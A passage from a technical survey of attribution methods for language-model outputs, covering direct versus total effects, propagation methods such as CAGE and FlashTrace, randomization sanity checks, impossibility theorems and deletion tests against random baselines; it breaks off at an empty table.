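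A step map can omit an input's entire effect. Suppose an input $a = 2$ makes the model write "A" with probability $1/(1+e^{-a}) = 0.88$ and "B" otherwise. The model then answers "yes" with probability 0.9 after "A" and 0.1 after "B", whatever the value of $a$. Setting $a$ to zero lowers the overall probability of "yes" from 0.805 to 0.5, yet the step map for "yes" gives $a$ a score of zero.

Explaining the whole response closes this gap, because the summed log-probability includes $\log p(y_1 \mid x)$. It has an exact relation to the total effect:

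$$\nabla \log P(y_2 \mid x) = \sum_{y_1} p(y_1 \mid y_2, x)\, \nabla \log p(y_1, y_2 \mid x)$$

The gradient of the answer's overall log-probability is the average whole-response gradient over all texts that end in that answer. In the example, the whole-response gradient is 0.12 if the model wrote "A" and −0.88 if it wrote "B". Since 98.5% of "yes" answers follow "A", the average for "yes" is 0.10.

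A single response therefore gives a noisy estimate of the total effect. Its gradient includes the prompt's influence on wording that made no difference to the answer, and that influence cancels only when averaged over many responses with the same answer. For long reasoning, this means generating and attributing many texts. Most recent methods instead try to recover the indirect influence from one response.

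Which effect to measure depends on the question. The direct effect is needed to tell whether a translation model was still using the source when it generated a certain word, while the total effect is usually needed to find the part of a prompt that led to a wrong answer.

### Source and prefix shares in translation

Research on encoder-decoder models began by measuring the direct effect of the source and the prefix on each prediction. Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020), in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, used layer-wise relevance propagation to divide each prediction between the two, with shares that add up to one. They trained English–French models on 1 to 30 million sentence pairs and averaged the shares over 1,000 test pairs of equal length.

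The source's share of the attribution fell as the translation grew, and it dropped sharply at the end-of-sentence token. Models trained on more data relied more on the source and concentrated their attribution on fewer source tokens. When Voita and colleagues replaced the prefix with an unrelated sentence in the target language, the source's share dropped even if the prefix was only one token long. They connect this to hallucination, in which a model writes fluent text that has little to do with the source.

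These shares depend on the propagation rule. The team counted only positive contributions because maps that also used negative ones looked unreasonable, which is a judgment of plausibility. The number of tokens may also affect the shares. In the Dutch translation of "The teacher loses her job", the source share of the gradient scores falls similarly as the prefix grows, but it would fall nearly as much if every token had the same score.

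| Output | Source share of printed scores | Source share if every token scored equally |
| --- | --- | --- |
| De | 100% | 100% |
| leraar | 70% | 83% |
| verliest | 71% | 71% |
| zijn | 54% | 63% |
| baan | 52% | 56% |

Comparisons at a fixed position, such as those between models trained on different amounts of data, don't have this problem.

*Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2022) measures the split between source and prefix influence for single predictions, using a method called ALTI+. An attention block's output is a sum of vectors, one for each input token plus the block's own previous state. ALTI+ scores each vector by how close it is to the sum, then multiplies these scores through the layers. To study hallucination, Ferrando and colleagues inserted an unknown-word token into the prefix and kept the cases where an acceptable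 translation became almost entirely wrong. The source share was much lower in these cases. It was also low when the multilingual model M2M-100 translated from English into Zulu or Xhosa, for which it had little training data. ALTI+ stops before the softmax over the vocabulary, so unlike a gradient, it cannot explain why the model chose one word over another.

Later work applied the same kind of analysis to other systems. For example, *An Empirical study of Unsupervised Neural Machine Translation* (2023) measured source and target relevance in models that learn to translate without paired sentences.

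These shares measure only direct effects. A falling source share doesn't mean that later words depend less on the source overall, because the prefix is a translation of the source. In the Dutch example, *leraar* contributes to *zijn*, but the model wrote *leraar* because the source contained "teacher".

### CAGE

In December 2025, Walker and Ewetz proposed CAGE (Context Attribution via Graph Explanations), which follows such chains back to the prompt. CAGE starts from the full attribution table, including the prefix columns, which can be computed with any attribution method. It replaces negative scores with zero and divides each row by its sum, so the scores in each row add up to 1. If an earlier output token accounts for 0.8 of a later token's attribution, CAGE passes 0.8 of the earlier token's dependence on the prompt to the later token.

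Suppose a prompt has tokens $a$ and $b$, and the model writes $g_1$ and then $g_2$.

| Row | $a$ | $b$ | $g_1$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $g_1$, direct | 0.9 | 0.1 | |
| $g_2$, direct | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| $g_2$, propagated | 0.82 | 0.18 | |

The direct scores for $g_2$ put $a$ and $b$ level. Following the path through $g_1$ gives $a$ a score of $0.1 + 0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.82$ and $b$ a score of $0.1 + 0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.18$. With $A$ for the matrix of shares and $I$ for the identity matrix, one formula does this for every token at once:

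$$A(I - A)^{-1} = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots$$

The entries of $A^k$ are sums over all paths of $k$ steps. Every path runs backwards through the text and must end in the prompt, so the series is finite.

Walker and Ewetz compared these scores with ordinary direct scores, using five ways of filling the table and four Llama and Qwen models. One test used arithmetic word problems with irrelevant sentences inserted among the relevant ones, and attributed the final sentence of the model's solution. The results for integrated gradients were:

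| Model | Coverage, direct | Coverage, CAGE | RISE, direct | RISE, CAGE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 3B | 0.551 | 0.635 | 0.257 | 0.229 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.160 | 0.151 | 0.429 | 0.412 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.382 | 0.414 | 0.310 | 0.297 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.582 | 0.580 | 0.204 | 0.196 |

Coverage (higher is better) is the fraction of relevant sentences that receive between half and one and a half times an equal share of the attribution. Integrated gradients on Llama 3 8B left most relevant sentences outside that range with or without CAGE, but CAGE improved its deletion scores, with MAS falling from 0.603 to 0.508. Across all methods, CAGE improved coverage in 17 of 20 comparisons and deletion scores in all 120.

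But coverage is a weak test. In the paper's illustrated example, relevant and irrelevant sentences alternate. With $n$ relevant sentences and at most $n$ irrelevant ones, a uniform map gives each relevant sentence at least $1/(2n)$ of the attribution, which is half of an equal share and just enough to count. The map would get a perfect coverage score without separating relevant sentences from irrelevant ones. Anything that spreads attribution more evenly can therefore raise coverage, and propagation may do so because it averages many rows.

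The RISE results are better evidence because they depend only on the order of the sentences. But the method that fills the table often matters more than the propagation. On MoreHopQA, a set of questions that require several facts and a further reasoning step, CAGE improved the score of integrated gradients on Llama 3 8B from 0.474 to 0.412. Replacing each prompt sentence and measuring the drop in probability scored 0.341 without propagation and 0.307 with it.

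### How far influence can be multiplied

Multiplying shares assumes that an output sentence passes on its sources in the same proportions in which it drew on them. Suppose a model writes "Ann, who lives in Paris, has 12 pens", drawing half from a prompt sentence about Paris and half from one about pens. If the answer draws 0.8 of its attribution from this sentence, CAGE gives the prompt sentence about Paris a score of 0.4, even though the answer uses only the number. Using a separate row for each token reduces this problem, but the experiments use whole sentences.

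Dropping negative scores hides any input that made the generated text less likely. If the prompt contains a misleading hint and the model reasons correctly despite it, the hint may have a strongly negative score for the reasoning, but CAGE sets that score to zero. Setting negative scores to zero also keeps the positive half of any random noise, which flattens the attribution map.

Another drawback of making every row sum to one is that a row with raw scores near zero counts as much as a row with strong scores, and the prompt always receives a total of one. CAGE therefore cannot show that a token came mostly from what the model learned in training rather than from the prompt.

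Walker and Ewetz describe CAGE as an abstraction rather than an account of the model's internal computation. They argue that the constraints keep it stable by preventing negative scores from flipping signs along paths and large scores from multiplying until one sentence dominates. They tested this on 100 MoreHopQA questions with Qwen 3 8B. When the table was filled by replacing sentences, RISE was 0.186 with both constraints, 0.212 without the division by row sums and 0.214 without either. When it was filled using integrated gradients multiplied by attention weights, RISE was 0.351, 0.346 and 0.354, respectively. Walker and Ewetz conclude that relaxing either constraint consistently makes results worse, but the differences are negligible for the gradient-based method. With the larger Qwen 3 14B, propagation itself improved that method's RISE only from 0.335 to 0.332.

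The deletion test also cannot fully check what CAGE is meant to find, because it keeps the response fixed and so doesn't let the model write different reasoning after a sentence of the prompt is deleted. In the pens example, deleting "3 boxes" would make the written "3 × 4 = 12" less likely. A test that scores the whole response would detect this, but one that scored only "10" would detect almost nothing. Measuring the total effect on the answer requires generating a new response after the deletion.

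### The cost of long outputs

CAGE needs a row for every generated token, and filling the table takes far longer than multiplying the shares. In *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) estimate that integrated gradients can take more than 10 hours to explain a 5,000-token output. With 20 steps per row, computing the rows separately takes 100,000 passes, compared with 20 for a single map of the whole response. The estimate is plausible, since 10 hours allows about a third of a second per pass.

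Memory is another limit. Pan and colleagues could not report deletion scores for integrated gradients because the method ran out of memory on five GPUs, with 400 GB in total, for most of the long-text samples.

Their own method, FlashTrace, doesn't use gradients. Like ALTI+, it measures how close one token's contribution $z$ lies to the vector $y$ that it helps to form:

$$\max\big(0,\ \lVert y \rVert_1 - \lVert y - z \rVert_1\big)$$

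For $y = (3, 1)$, a contribution of $(2, 0)$ scores $4 - 2 = 2$, and a contribution of $(-1, 0)$ scores zero. FlashTrace saves time by explaining a whole span of output at once. In attention, source token $j$ contributes its vector $v_j$ to each output position $i$, scaled by the attention weight $\alpha_{ij}$. The vector is the same for every position, so

$$\sum_i \alpha_{ij}\, v_j = v_j \sum_i \alpha_{ij}$$

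If three output tokens give a source token weights of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2, FlashTrace adds the weights and multiplies the long vector once, by 0.6. For a 5,000-token output, FlashTrace took less than 20 seconds, while information flow routes (IFR), a related method that scores each output token separately, took over 38 minutes. Pan and colleagues report a speed-up of more than 130 times. However, contributions to different output tokens can cancel in the sum, as they do when we add gradients before taking a norm.

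### Following the reasoning back to the prompt

Pan and colleagues wanted a fast method because they had found that much of an answer's attribution goes to the model's written reasoning instead of the prompt. In a pilot study, Qwen3-8B had to follow a variable through a long text. As its reasoning grew longer, the share of the answer's attribution that fell on reasoning tokens rose from about 80% to over 90%. The study also measured recovery, the share of relevant prompt tokens that appear among the top-scoring 10% of the prompt. Recovery fell from 26% when the model answered directly to less than 10% when it reasoned first. The pilot used a single example, so it does not show how common the problem is.

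Pan and colleagues call this a drop in faithfulness, but high scores on reasoning tokens may accurately describe the direct effect. If the model copies its answer from the last line of its reasoning, a faithful map of direct effects should highlight that line. The map is inaccurate only as a description of the total effect.

FlashTrace therefore works backwards in hops. It first attributes the answer to everything before it. The scores that land on reasoning tokens then become weights, and a second pass attributes the weighted sum of those tokens. If $\rho_0$ is the share that the reasoning received in the first pass, the final score of prompt token $i$ is

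$$w_i = w_i^{(0)} + \rho_0\, w_i^{(1)}$$

where the superscripts 0 and 1 mark scores from the first and second pass. Further hops add further terms, but the main experiments stop here. This can leave much of the attribution inside the reasoning. If reasoning tokens receive 90% in the first pass and 80% in the second, the prompt gets $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.2 = 0.28$, and the other 72% never reaches it. CAGE follows every path to its end.

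The same shortcut works with gradients. For gradient × input, a weighted sum of step maps equals the map of the weighted sum $\sum_t w_t \log p_t$, so one backward pass can attribute a whole reasoning text with any set of weights. Attributing an answer with one hop would take two backward passes in total. Pan and colleagues did not include a gradient version of this kind in their comparisons.

The table shows recovery on five of their tasks, with prompts of 1,024 tokens. A random map would recover 10% on average.

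| Task | IFR | AttnLRP | FlashTrace |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Find 2 keys | 47.1% | 21.5% | 48.3% |
| Find 8 keys | 1.2% | 7.6% | 7.5% |
| Follow a variable, 4 steps | 25.3% | 22.9% | 75.5% |
| Follow a variable, 10 steps | 15.5% | 17.3% | 51.4% |
| HotpotQA | 26.8% | 18.9% | 38.4% |

FlashTrace's lead is largest where the model must follow a chain, which is where indirect influence should matter most. With eight keys, all three methods do worse than random scores. In the deletion test on MoreHopQA, FlashTrace had a RISE of 0.128, compared with 0.146 for IFR. On competition mathematics, the two were almost equal, at 0.348 and 0.354. DeltaTrace, which explains the whole response without hops, later beat FlashTrace on most tasks.

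The paper credits recursion for the improvement, but its own comparison on MoreHopQA doesn't support this.

| Hops | RISE | MAS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.127 | 0.209 |
| 1 | 0.128 | 0.205 |
| 2 | 0.130 | 0.206 |
| 3 | 0.133 | 0.209 |

Removing the recursion changes almost nothing, so FlashTrace's lead over IFR on this dataset must come from something else, perhaps from treating the answer as a single span. The test may also be insensitive to recursion, because it measures the probability of the reasoning and the answer together while keeping both fixed. Pan and colleagues did not repeat the comparison on the variable-following tasks, where recursion could help most.

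Finer recursion seemed to help. Applying IFR to every reasoning token separately and following the scores back lowered RISE on MoreHopQA to 0.116, from 0.146 for plain IFR. This took 11.2 seconds per example, compared with 0.72 for FlashTrace.

Stronger evidence comes from models that reason about images. In *Tracing the Evidence*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) add up all paths with nearly the same formula as CAGE, but multiply each step by a constant instead of making rows sum to one. In one example, a model's reasoning depends on a police officer's cap. Direct attribution ranks the relevant image patch 164th of 176, following the strongest path ranks it 51st, and adding up all paths ranks it second. Across six sets of visual questions, leaving out the indirect paths worsened the deletion score from 0.187 to 0.273. Yuan and colleagues also multiply each token's score by a factor that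 grows with the attribution it receives from earlier tokens, so the comparison may not isolate the effect of the paths. Their direct scores come from attention and value vectors, so it is unclear how much gradient maps would gain from including indirect paths.

### Conversations of several turns

An AI agent may look up a customer's booking, summarize it, and rely on the summary several messages later. *Tokengeist* traces such influence recursively through whole messages. Starting from a phrase in a reply, it scores all earlier messages and keeps the top three, then repeats the process for any of those that the assistant wrote, up to eight levels deep. A path ends when it reaches a user message. When it reaches a tool's output, the path continues to the request that produced the output, because a program wrote it and there is no model prediction to attribute.

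In one airline conversation, the agent promises that travel insurance will cover a refund. A single pass gives the highest score to the message confirming the cancellation, which contains nothing about insurance. The recursive search finds the message where the customer gave a health reason and the one with the customer's ID, which the agent had used to look up the insurance.

The paper tests this on 3,970 phrases from customer-service and other tool-using conversations. In the longer set of conversations, with Llama 3.1 8B and average attention weights as the base method, recursion raised the share of original sources found from 18.6% to 89.1%. F1, which also penalizes wrong messages, rose from 24.4% to 67.8%, so the improvement did not come merely from returning more messages. Automatically linking tool outputs to their requests accounted for at most 4 percentage points of the gain in sources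 found.

These results concern the flow of information through a transcript more than influence inside a model. Language models produced the reference answers, and three of the paper's authors reviewed the answers for 100 phrases. GPT-4.1 wrote the longer conversations, but other models supplied the attention scores. Recursion raised the share of sources found from 39.8% to 76.5% even for a base method that only compares the meaning of texts and does not use a model's internals. None of the base methods uses gradients, and the paper notes that errors in a base method carry over into the recursive search.

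## Randomization checks: does a map depend on the model and on the output

An attribution map should at least change when the model or the output being explained changes. A method that only compares the meanings of texts, like one of the base methods in the Tokengeist experiments, gives the same map for every model. Such a map may look plausible, but it can't be used to find a fault in a particular model.

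*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) turned this requirement into two tests for image classifiers. The weight test replaces a network's trained weights with random ones and compares the maps for the same image before and after. It can randomize a single layer and leave the others trained, or, in the cascading version, start at the output layer and work down until no trained weights remain. The label test shuffles the training labels and trains a new network until it has memorized them. That network has learned no general relation between images and labels, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

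The plain gradient maps changed in both tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values during the backward pass, produced almost the same maps with all the weights randomized. Adebayo and colleagues compare such maps to the output of an edge detector, which outlines the objects in a photo without a classifier.

For gradient × input and integrated gradients, the rank correlation between signed scores fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. The correlation between absolute scores stayed high, and the outline of a bird remained visible. This happens because the gradient is multiplied by the input, so a black pixel with value 0 scores zero whatever its gradient.

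The effect should be weaker for text. If a token's gradient is random and unrelated to its embedding $e$, the typical size of $e \cdot g$ is proportional to the embedding's length. For two independent random gradients with normally distributed entries, the correlation between the logarithms of the absolute scores is

$$r = \frac{\text{Var}(\log \lVert e \rVert)}{\text{Var}(\log \lVert e \rVert) + \pi^2/8}$$

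If embedding lengths typically differ by about 20%, so that their logarithms have a standard deviation of 0.2, the correlation is 0.03. The same formula applies to single pixels, with brightness in place of length. If the logarithm of brightness has a standard deviation of 2, which is possible in an image with very dark and very bright areas, the correlation is 0.76.

### Tests on text classifiers

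Weight randomization tests on translation models or text-generating language models are hard to find. Two studies from 2021 tested text classifiers and reached opposite conclusions.

In *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021) used four BERT-type models and four datasets, including movie reviews and short biographies. They randomized only the layers on top of the pretrained encoder and reduced gradients to one score per token by taking the norm. To compare two maps, they took the top-scoring quarter of tokens in each and divided the number of tokens in both sets by the number in at least one. They also compared two models that were trained from different random starting points and made almost the same predictions. KernelSHAP, in the second-to-last row, estimates each token's effect by hiding many combinations of tokens.

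| Method | Overlap, trained and randomized | Overlap, two trained models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient norm | 69% | 68% |
| SmoothGrad | 64% | 67% |
| Integrated gradients | 50% | 56% |
| KernelSHAP | 29% | 65% |
| Expected by chance | 14% | 14% |

An overlap of 69% means that the two sets share 82% of their tokens. Replacing the trained output layers with untrained ones therefore changed the gradient norm no more than training a second, equivalent model did.

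In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) ran the full cascade on a BERT sentiment classifier. They used integrated gradients and summed the signed products over the embedding dimensions. The median similarity between maps was close to zero from the first step, which randomized only the classification layer. They concluded that gradient methods are more sensitive to the model's weights for text than for images. However, they used only ten random draws per layer and at most ten sentences.

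The studies treat signs differently, which could explain much of their disagreement. If the trained encoder has reduced a review mostly to a position on a scale from negative to positive, a random output layer either keeps that scale or reverses it. Signed maps then correlate positively in about half the draws and negatively in the rest, so the median is near zero even if every map highlights the same words. Reversing the scale doesn't change the norms. Kokhlikyan and colleagues found that rank correlations varied more for text than for images, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. Reporting the absolute value of each draw's correlation would show whether it is correct.

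Grouping tokens into sentences seems to make maps depend more on the model. *More Than Words* (2021) found less overlap between trained and untrained models for sentence maps than for token maps in 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. With BERT on movie reviews, the quarter of sentences that SHAP ranked highest for the trained model had no sentence in common with the top quarter for the untrained model 49% of the time. But this often happens by chance when a review has few sentences. If a review has eight, two randomly chosen pairs have no sentence in common 54% of the time.

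Zafar and colleagues also found that on the untrained models, every method beat random scores at identifying tokens whose removal changes the prediction. They count this as a failure. I disagree, because an untrained model's output also depends on its input, and a faithful map of that model should predict how removing tokens changes the output. They are still right that a deletion score on a trained model is easier to interpret next to the score on an untrained one.

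Differences between the attribution maps of two equivalent trained models aren't necessarily errors either. If a review contains both "great" and "wonderful", one model may rely on the first word and the other on the second. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features carry overlapping information, no ranking can simultaneously be faithful to each model, stay the same across all equally good models, and order every pair of features.

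### Designing a test for generated text

A language model with random weights writes gibberish, so a test that lets it generate a new response changes the weights, the output and the prefix at once. Fixed-response scoring avoids this by computing attributions for the trained model's response under both the trained and the random weights.

Randomization checks should compare maps one output token at a time, because a summed map can change just because the tokens' relative weights change, even if the contrast behind each step map stays the same. With a vocabulary of 50,000, a randomized model gives each token a probability of around 0.00002, so the confidence factor $1-p$ in the log-probability's gradient is almost 1 for every token. In the trained model, this factor is 0.01 for a token with a probability of 0.99 and 0.5 for a token with a probability of 0.5, so randomization increases the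 first token's weight much more.

Some features of a map, such as its dependence on token position, can also remain after all trained weights are lost. A newly initialized attention layer spreads its weight almost evenly over the tokens available to it. With two such layers and four tokens, ignoring residual connections, the tokens' shares of influence on the last position are 0.52, 0.27, 0.15 and 0.06, in order, because later positions also pass on information from the first token. If the trained model's map also favours the first token, for example because that token is an attention sink, the two maps will correlate for unrelated reasons.

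Embeddings are another source of stability. Many language models have tied embeddings, meaning the output layer reuses the input embedding table. In these models, a cascade that starts by randomizing the output layer also randomizes the input embeddings. If we leave the shared table intact, residual connections still carry the last input token's embedding to the output layer, which takes its dot product with the embedding of the explained token. Apart from normalization, this part of the logit depends on no other weights.

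Word frequency can have a similar effect if common and rare words have embeddings of different lengths. Normalization divides gradients by the vector's length, so tokens with short embeddings tend to have large gradient norms in any model. We can check for this by correlating the trained model's map with embedding length and position alone.

These are reasons to report rank correlations for both signed and absolute scores, over several random draws, with special tokens left out. For encoder-decoder models, randomizing only the cross-attention would also help. If the source map changes little under this test, it is weak evidence of how the decoder selects source words.

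The label test takes a lot of compute for a large language model, because the labels are the training text. For translation, one could use less compute by fine-tuning a model on source sentences paired with the wrong translations. Unless the model memorizes the pairs, it should learn to write fluent text while ignoring the source, and the source's share of the attribution should fall. Rescaling the source scores to sum to one would hide this fall.

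### Objections and revised tests

Noise alone can produce a good result. Suppose two maps contain exactly the same pattern, with variance $\sigma_s^2$, plus independent noise with variance $\sigma_n^2$. Their correlation is

$$r = \frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_n^2}$$

If the noise has nine times the variance of the pattern, the correlation is 0.1, even though the pattern doesn't depend on the weights at all. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) similarly prove, in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, that maps of pure noise get close to the best possible score on the test when similarity is measured with SSIM, a common measure for images. The test therefore favours gradients, because they are noisy.

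Binder and colleagues also show that randomizing from the top down leaves much of the model intact. If the lower layers filter out part of the input, random layers above them can't make the output depend on it, so a faithful map gives that part a low score both before and after randomization. Skip connections preserve still more. In a ResNet-34 image classifier, which has such connections, the scores for the 1,000 classes were still clearly correlated with the original scores after one layer was randomized. A faithful map shouldn't change much when the model's output doesn't. The same argument applies to transformers, which have residual connections around every attention and feed-forward block. A cascading test should therefore measure how much the model's outputs have changed at each step.

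Ranking attribution methods by the weight randomization test can be seriously misleading. Binder and colleagues blurred the highest-scored regions of images and measured the effect on the predictions of three networks. Guided backpropagation clearly beat plain gradients, gradient × input and integrated gradients on this measure, even though it did badly in the randomization test. Binder and colleagues recommend using randomization only as a yes-or-no check for some dependence on the weights, not for ranking methods.

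The result of a randomization check also depends on the task. In a picture of a single handwritten digit, trained and untrained networks may both highlight the digit because there is nothing else to highlight. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) introduced tasks that avoid this problem, such as labelling a pair of photos when only one of them determines the answer. Guided backpropagation passed the check on these tasks. Ordinary translation has the same weakness as the single digit, because nearly every source word matters. A better test prompt might contain two sentences and ask for a translation of only the second.

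*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposes two revised tests. One of them, Smooth MPRT (model parameter randomization test), averages the maps over 50 noisy copies of the input before comparing them, and randomizes from the input layer upwards. Smooth MPRT raised the similarity scores of gradient methods, as expected from the noise argument. The largest gap between methods shrank only slightly, from 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another.

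Efficient MPRT doesn't compare the two maps directly. It sorts the scores of each map into bins, computes the entropy $\xi$ of the resulting histogram, and measures the relative rise after randomizing the whole model:

$$\frac{\xi_{\text{random}} - \xi_{\text{trained}}}{\xi_{\text{trained}}}$$

A faithful method should give a positive value, assuming that a random model's maps are more disordered. This entropy measures the spread of score values, unlike the entropy across tokens used earlier to measure flatness. If the randomized model's map is perfectly uniform, every score falls in one bin, so the histogram entropy is 0 and the test returns −1, the worst possible score. But a uniform map is correct if the randomized model ignores its input. *Playing the network backward* (2026), which applies the cascading test to image classifiers, found such constant maps and counted them as having zero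 similarity, a perfect score. Near-uniform maps of generated text could therefore pass or fail depending on which convention the tester adopts.

### Swapping the explained token

With generated text, we can check whether a map depends on the output without changing the model's weights. We keep the model, prompt and prefix fixed, explain a different vocabulary item at the same step, and see whether the map changes. A map that stays the same may still show which inputs matter for predicting anything at that position, but it can't explain why the model chose one token over another. Deletion tests can miss this problem, because methods that ignore the explained token can still do well in them.

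The choice of replacement token can determine whether a map passes the output check. Suppose two candidates, $y$ and $f$, share all the probability. As in the two-word case earlier, the gradient of $\log p_y$ is $(1-p)\,\nabla m$, where $p$ is the probability of $y$ and $m$ is its margin over $f$. The gradient of $\log p_f$ is $-p\,\nabla m$, which points in the opposite direction. Replacing $y$ with $f$ therefore changes the sign of every gradient × input score, but the gradient norm still ranks the tokens identically and always fails the check. With a third, unrelated token, the norm's ranking can change. Logit maps can fail for another reason. If they stay similar and keep their signs, a shift common to all logits probably dominates them.

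*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced integrated gradients and applied them to a translation system. When the system translated "good morning ladies and gentlemen" into German, most of the attribution for *und* went to "and", and most of the attribution for *morgen* went to "morning". The map changed with the output token, but the prefix changed too, and this is one hand-picked sentence.

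Ding and Koehn didn't run a swap, but their agreement test bears on the question because it includes cases where the model predicted the wrong verb number. In those cases, a map passes only if it scores a noun of that wrong number highest. Suppose a map ignored the prediction and favoured a noun of the grammatically correct number in a fraction $q$ of all sentences. It would pass in $q$ of the cases where the model was right and $1-q$ of those where it was wrong, so the two pass rates would add up to 100%. The table shows the results on newspaper sentences.

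| Model and method | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random scores | 54.6% | 45.4% | 100% |
| Transformer, gradient × input | 55.1% | 55.1% | 110% |
| Transformer, integrated gradients | 74.1% | 65.2% | 139% |
| Transformer, SmoothGrad | 85.1% | 73.7% | 159% |
| LSTM, gradient × input | 48.4% | 25.9% | 74% |
| LSTM, integrated gradients | 85.6% | 57.1% | 143% |
| LSTM, SmoothGrad | 80.5% | 62.9% | 143% |

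Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad appear to follow the prediction, while gradient × input barely follows it on the transformer and does worse than random on the LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one word at a time. However, the two columns use different sentences. Models tend to make mistakes where a noun of the wrong grammatical number is prominent, and a map that highlights prominent nouns would score well there without depending on the prediction. Explaining both verb forms for the same sentence would remove this problem.

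### Why passing is not enough

A map can pass the weight test, the label test and the token swap without explaining anything. Random scores would pass all three if they were seeded with the model's weights and the explained token, because they would then depend completely on both.

Gradients can also mislead in a model that passes randomization checks. Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, showed that a developer can alter a text classifier so that its gradients highlight irrelevant words while its predictions stay almost the same. The altered and original models agreed on 99% of sentiment labels and on 98% of labels for whether one sentence follows from another. The alteration mostly failed to distort integrated gradients, perhaps because they must sum to a difference in the model's output. Randomizing the weights wouldn't expose the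 alteration, because the misleading maps come from those weights and would disappear too.

### Impossibility theorems

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a different limitation of integrated gradients. It applies to any method that, like integrated gradients and SHAP, is both complete (in the sense used earlier) and linear. A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

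To illustrate the problem, suppose three models each take one input, and all three output 3 when the input is 2 and 0 when it is at its reference value of 0.

| Slope of the output near 2 | Integrated gradients | Gradient |
| --- | --- | --- |
| +1 | 3 | +1 |
| −1 | 3 | −1 |
| 0 | 3 | 0 |

Completeness requires the score to be 3 in every case, so we can't use it to determine whether raising the input slightly would raise the output, lower it or leave it unchanged.

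The theorem extends this to many features under two conditions. The reference must lie outside the neighbourhood of the input in question, and the class of models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that neighbourhood with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Neural networks of moderate size meet the second condition. If we then use the scores to decide which of two local behaviours a model has, the worst-case success rates for the two behaviours add up to at most 100%, which a coin flip also achieves.

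This result is about what the scores guarantee across all such models, so they may be easier to interpret for a particular trained model. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also tested trained networks on five tabular and three image datasets, but not on text. They measured how well the scores predicted whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. Integrated gradients and SHAP were close to random guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular tasks, but no method did much better than chance on images.

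The theorem doesn't cover several cases. For linear models, the scores give the right answer. The plain gradient correctly identifies sensitivity to sufficiently small changes. The gradient norm and gradient × input fall outside the theorem because neither is complete. The theorem also doesn't cover the effect of replacing a token with the reference, because the reference then lies inside the range of changes being considered. Integrated gradients give that effect exactly when there is one input, but with several inputs a single token's score can be far from it, as in the two-word saturation example.

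Running the model repeatedly on altered inputs also avoids this problem, but it can take many runs. Bilodeau and colleagues consider testing whether a 5% change in any of ten features can move the output by more than 1%, for models whose output changes no faster than their input. They calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect over 90% of the cases where it can, with no false alarms.

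## Removing input from decoder-only models: do gradient scores beat random ones

Weight randomization can show that a map depends on the model, but not that its scores are right. We can check the scores with a deletion test if we compare the result with removing the same number of tokens at random. On decoder-only models, gradient maps usually beat random scores in this test, but on some models and tasks they do no better. The best gradient method also differs from study to study.

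### ReAGent and the soft tests

In *ReAGent*, Zhao and Shan (2024) compared eight attribution methods with random scores on six models: two sizes of GPT-2, GPT-J, and three sizes of OPT, the largest with 6.7 billion parameters. Their own method, ReAGent, doesn't use gradients. It replaces a random 30% of the input tokens with guesses from a second model, RoBERTa, and records how much the probability of the explained token falls. A fall raises the replaced tokens' scores and lowers the others'. ReAGent repeats this until it can replace the lowest-scored 70% of the input and the model still ranks the explained token among its top three.

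Zhao and Shan judged the maps with two soft tests, which treat each score $s_i$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, as a probability. An ordinary deletion test uses only the order of the scores. Soft-NS (normalized soft sufficiency) keeps token $i$ with probability $s_i$ and otherwise replaces its embedding with zeros. Soft-NC (normalized soft comprehensiveness) removes token $i$ with probability $s_i$. If a map is faithful, the output should barely change in Soft-NS and change a lot in Soft-NC.

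Both tests measure change with the Hellinger distance between the original next-token distribution $p$ and the new one $q$:

$$H(p, q) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}} \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_v \left(\sqrt{p_v} - \sqrt{q_v}\right)^2}$$

The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. Writing $\Delta_0$ for the distance when every embedding is zero, the two results are

$$\text{Soft-NS} = \frac{\max(0,\ \Delta_0 - \Delta_{\text{kept}})}{\Delta_0} \qquad \text{Soft-NC} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{removed}}}{\Delta_0}$$

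Zhao and Shan use the whole distribution because the probability of a single token often fell almost to zero whatever they removed.

One of Zhao and Shan's three tasks, LongRA, tests a single word. For example, a prompt might mention Japan, add an unrelated sentence and end with "I was staying in the capital", which the model should continue with "Tokyo". The other two tasks have longer outputs. In TellMeWhy, the model explains why a character in a short story did something, and in WikiBio, it continues a biography. For these two tasks, Zhao and Shan tested every fifth output token and averaged the results.

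The table counts the model-task combinations in which a gradient method did significantly better than random scores. Gradient SHAP averages gradients at random points between the input and a set of reference inputs.

| Method | Soft-NS, GPT models | Soft-NS, OPT models | Soft-NC, GPT models | Soft-NC, OPT models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
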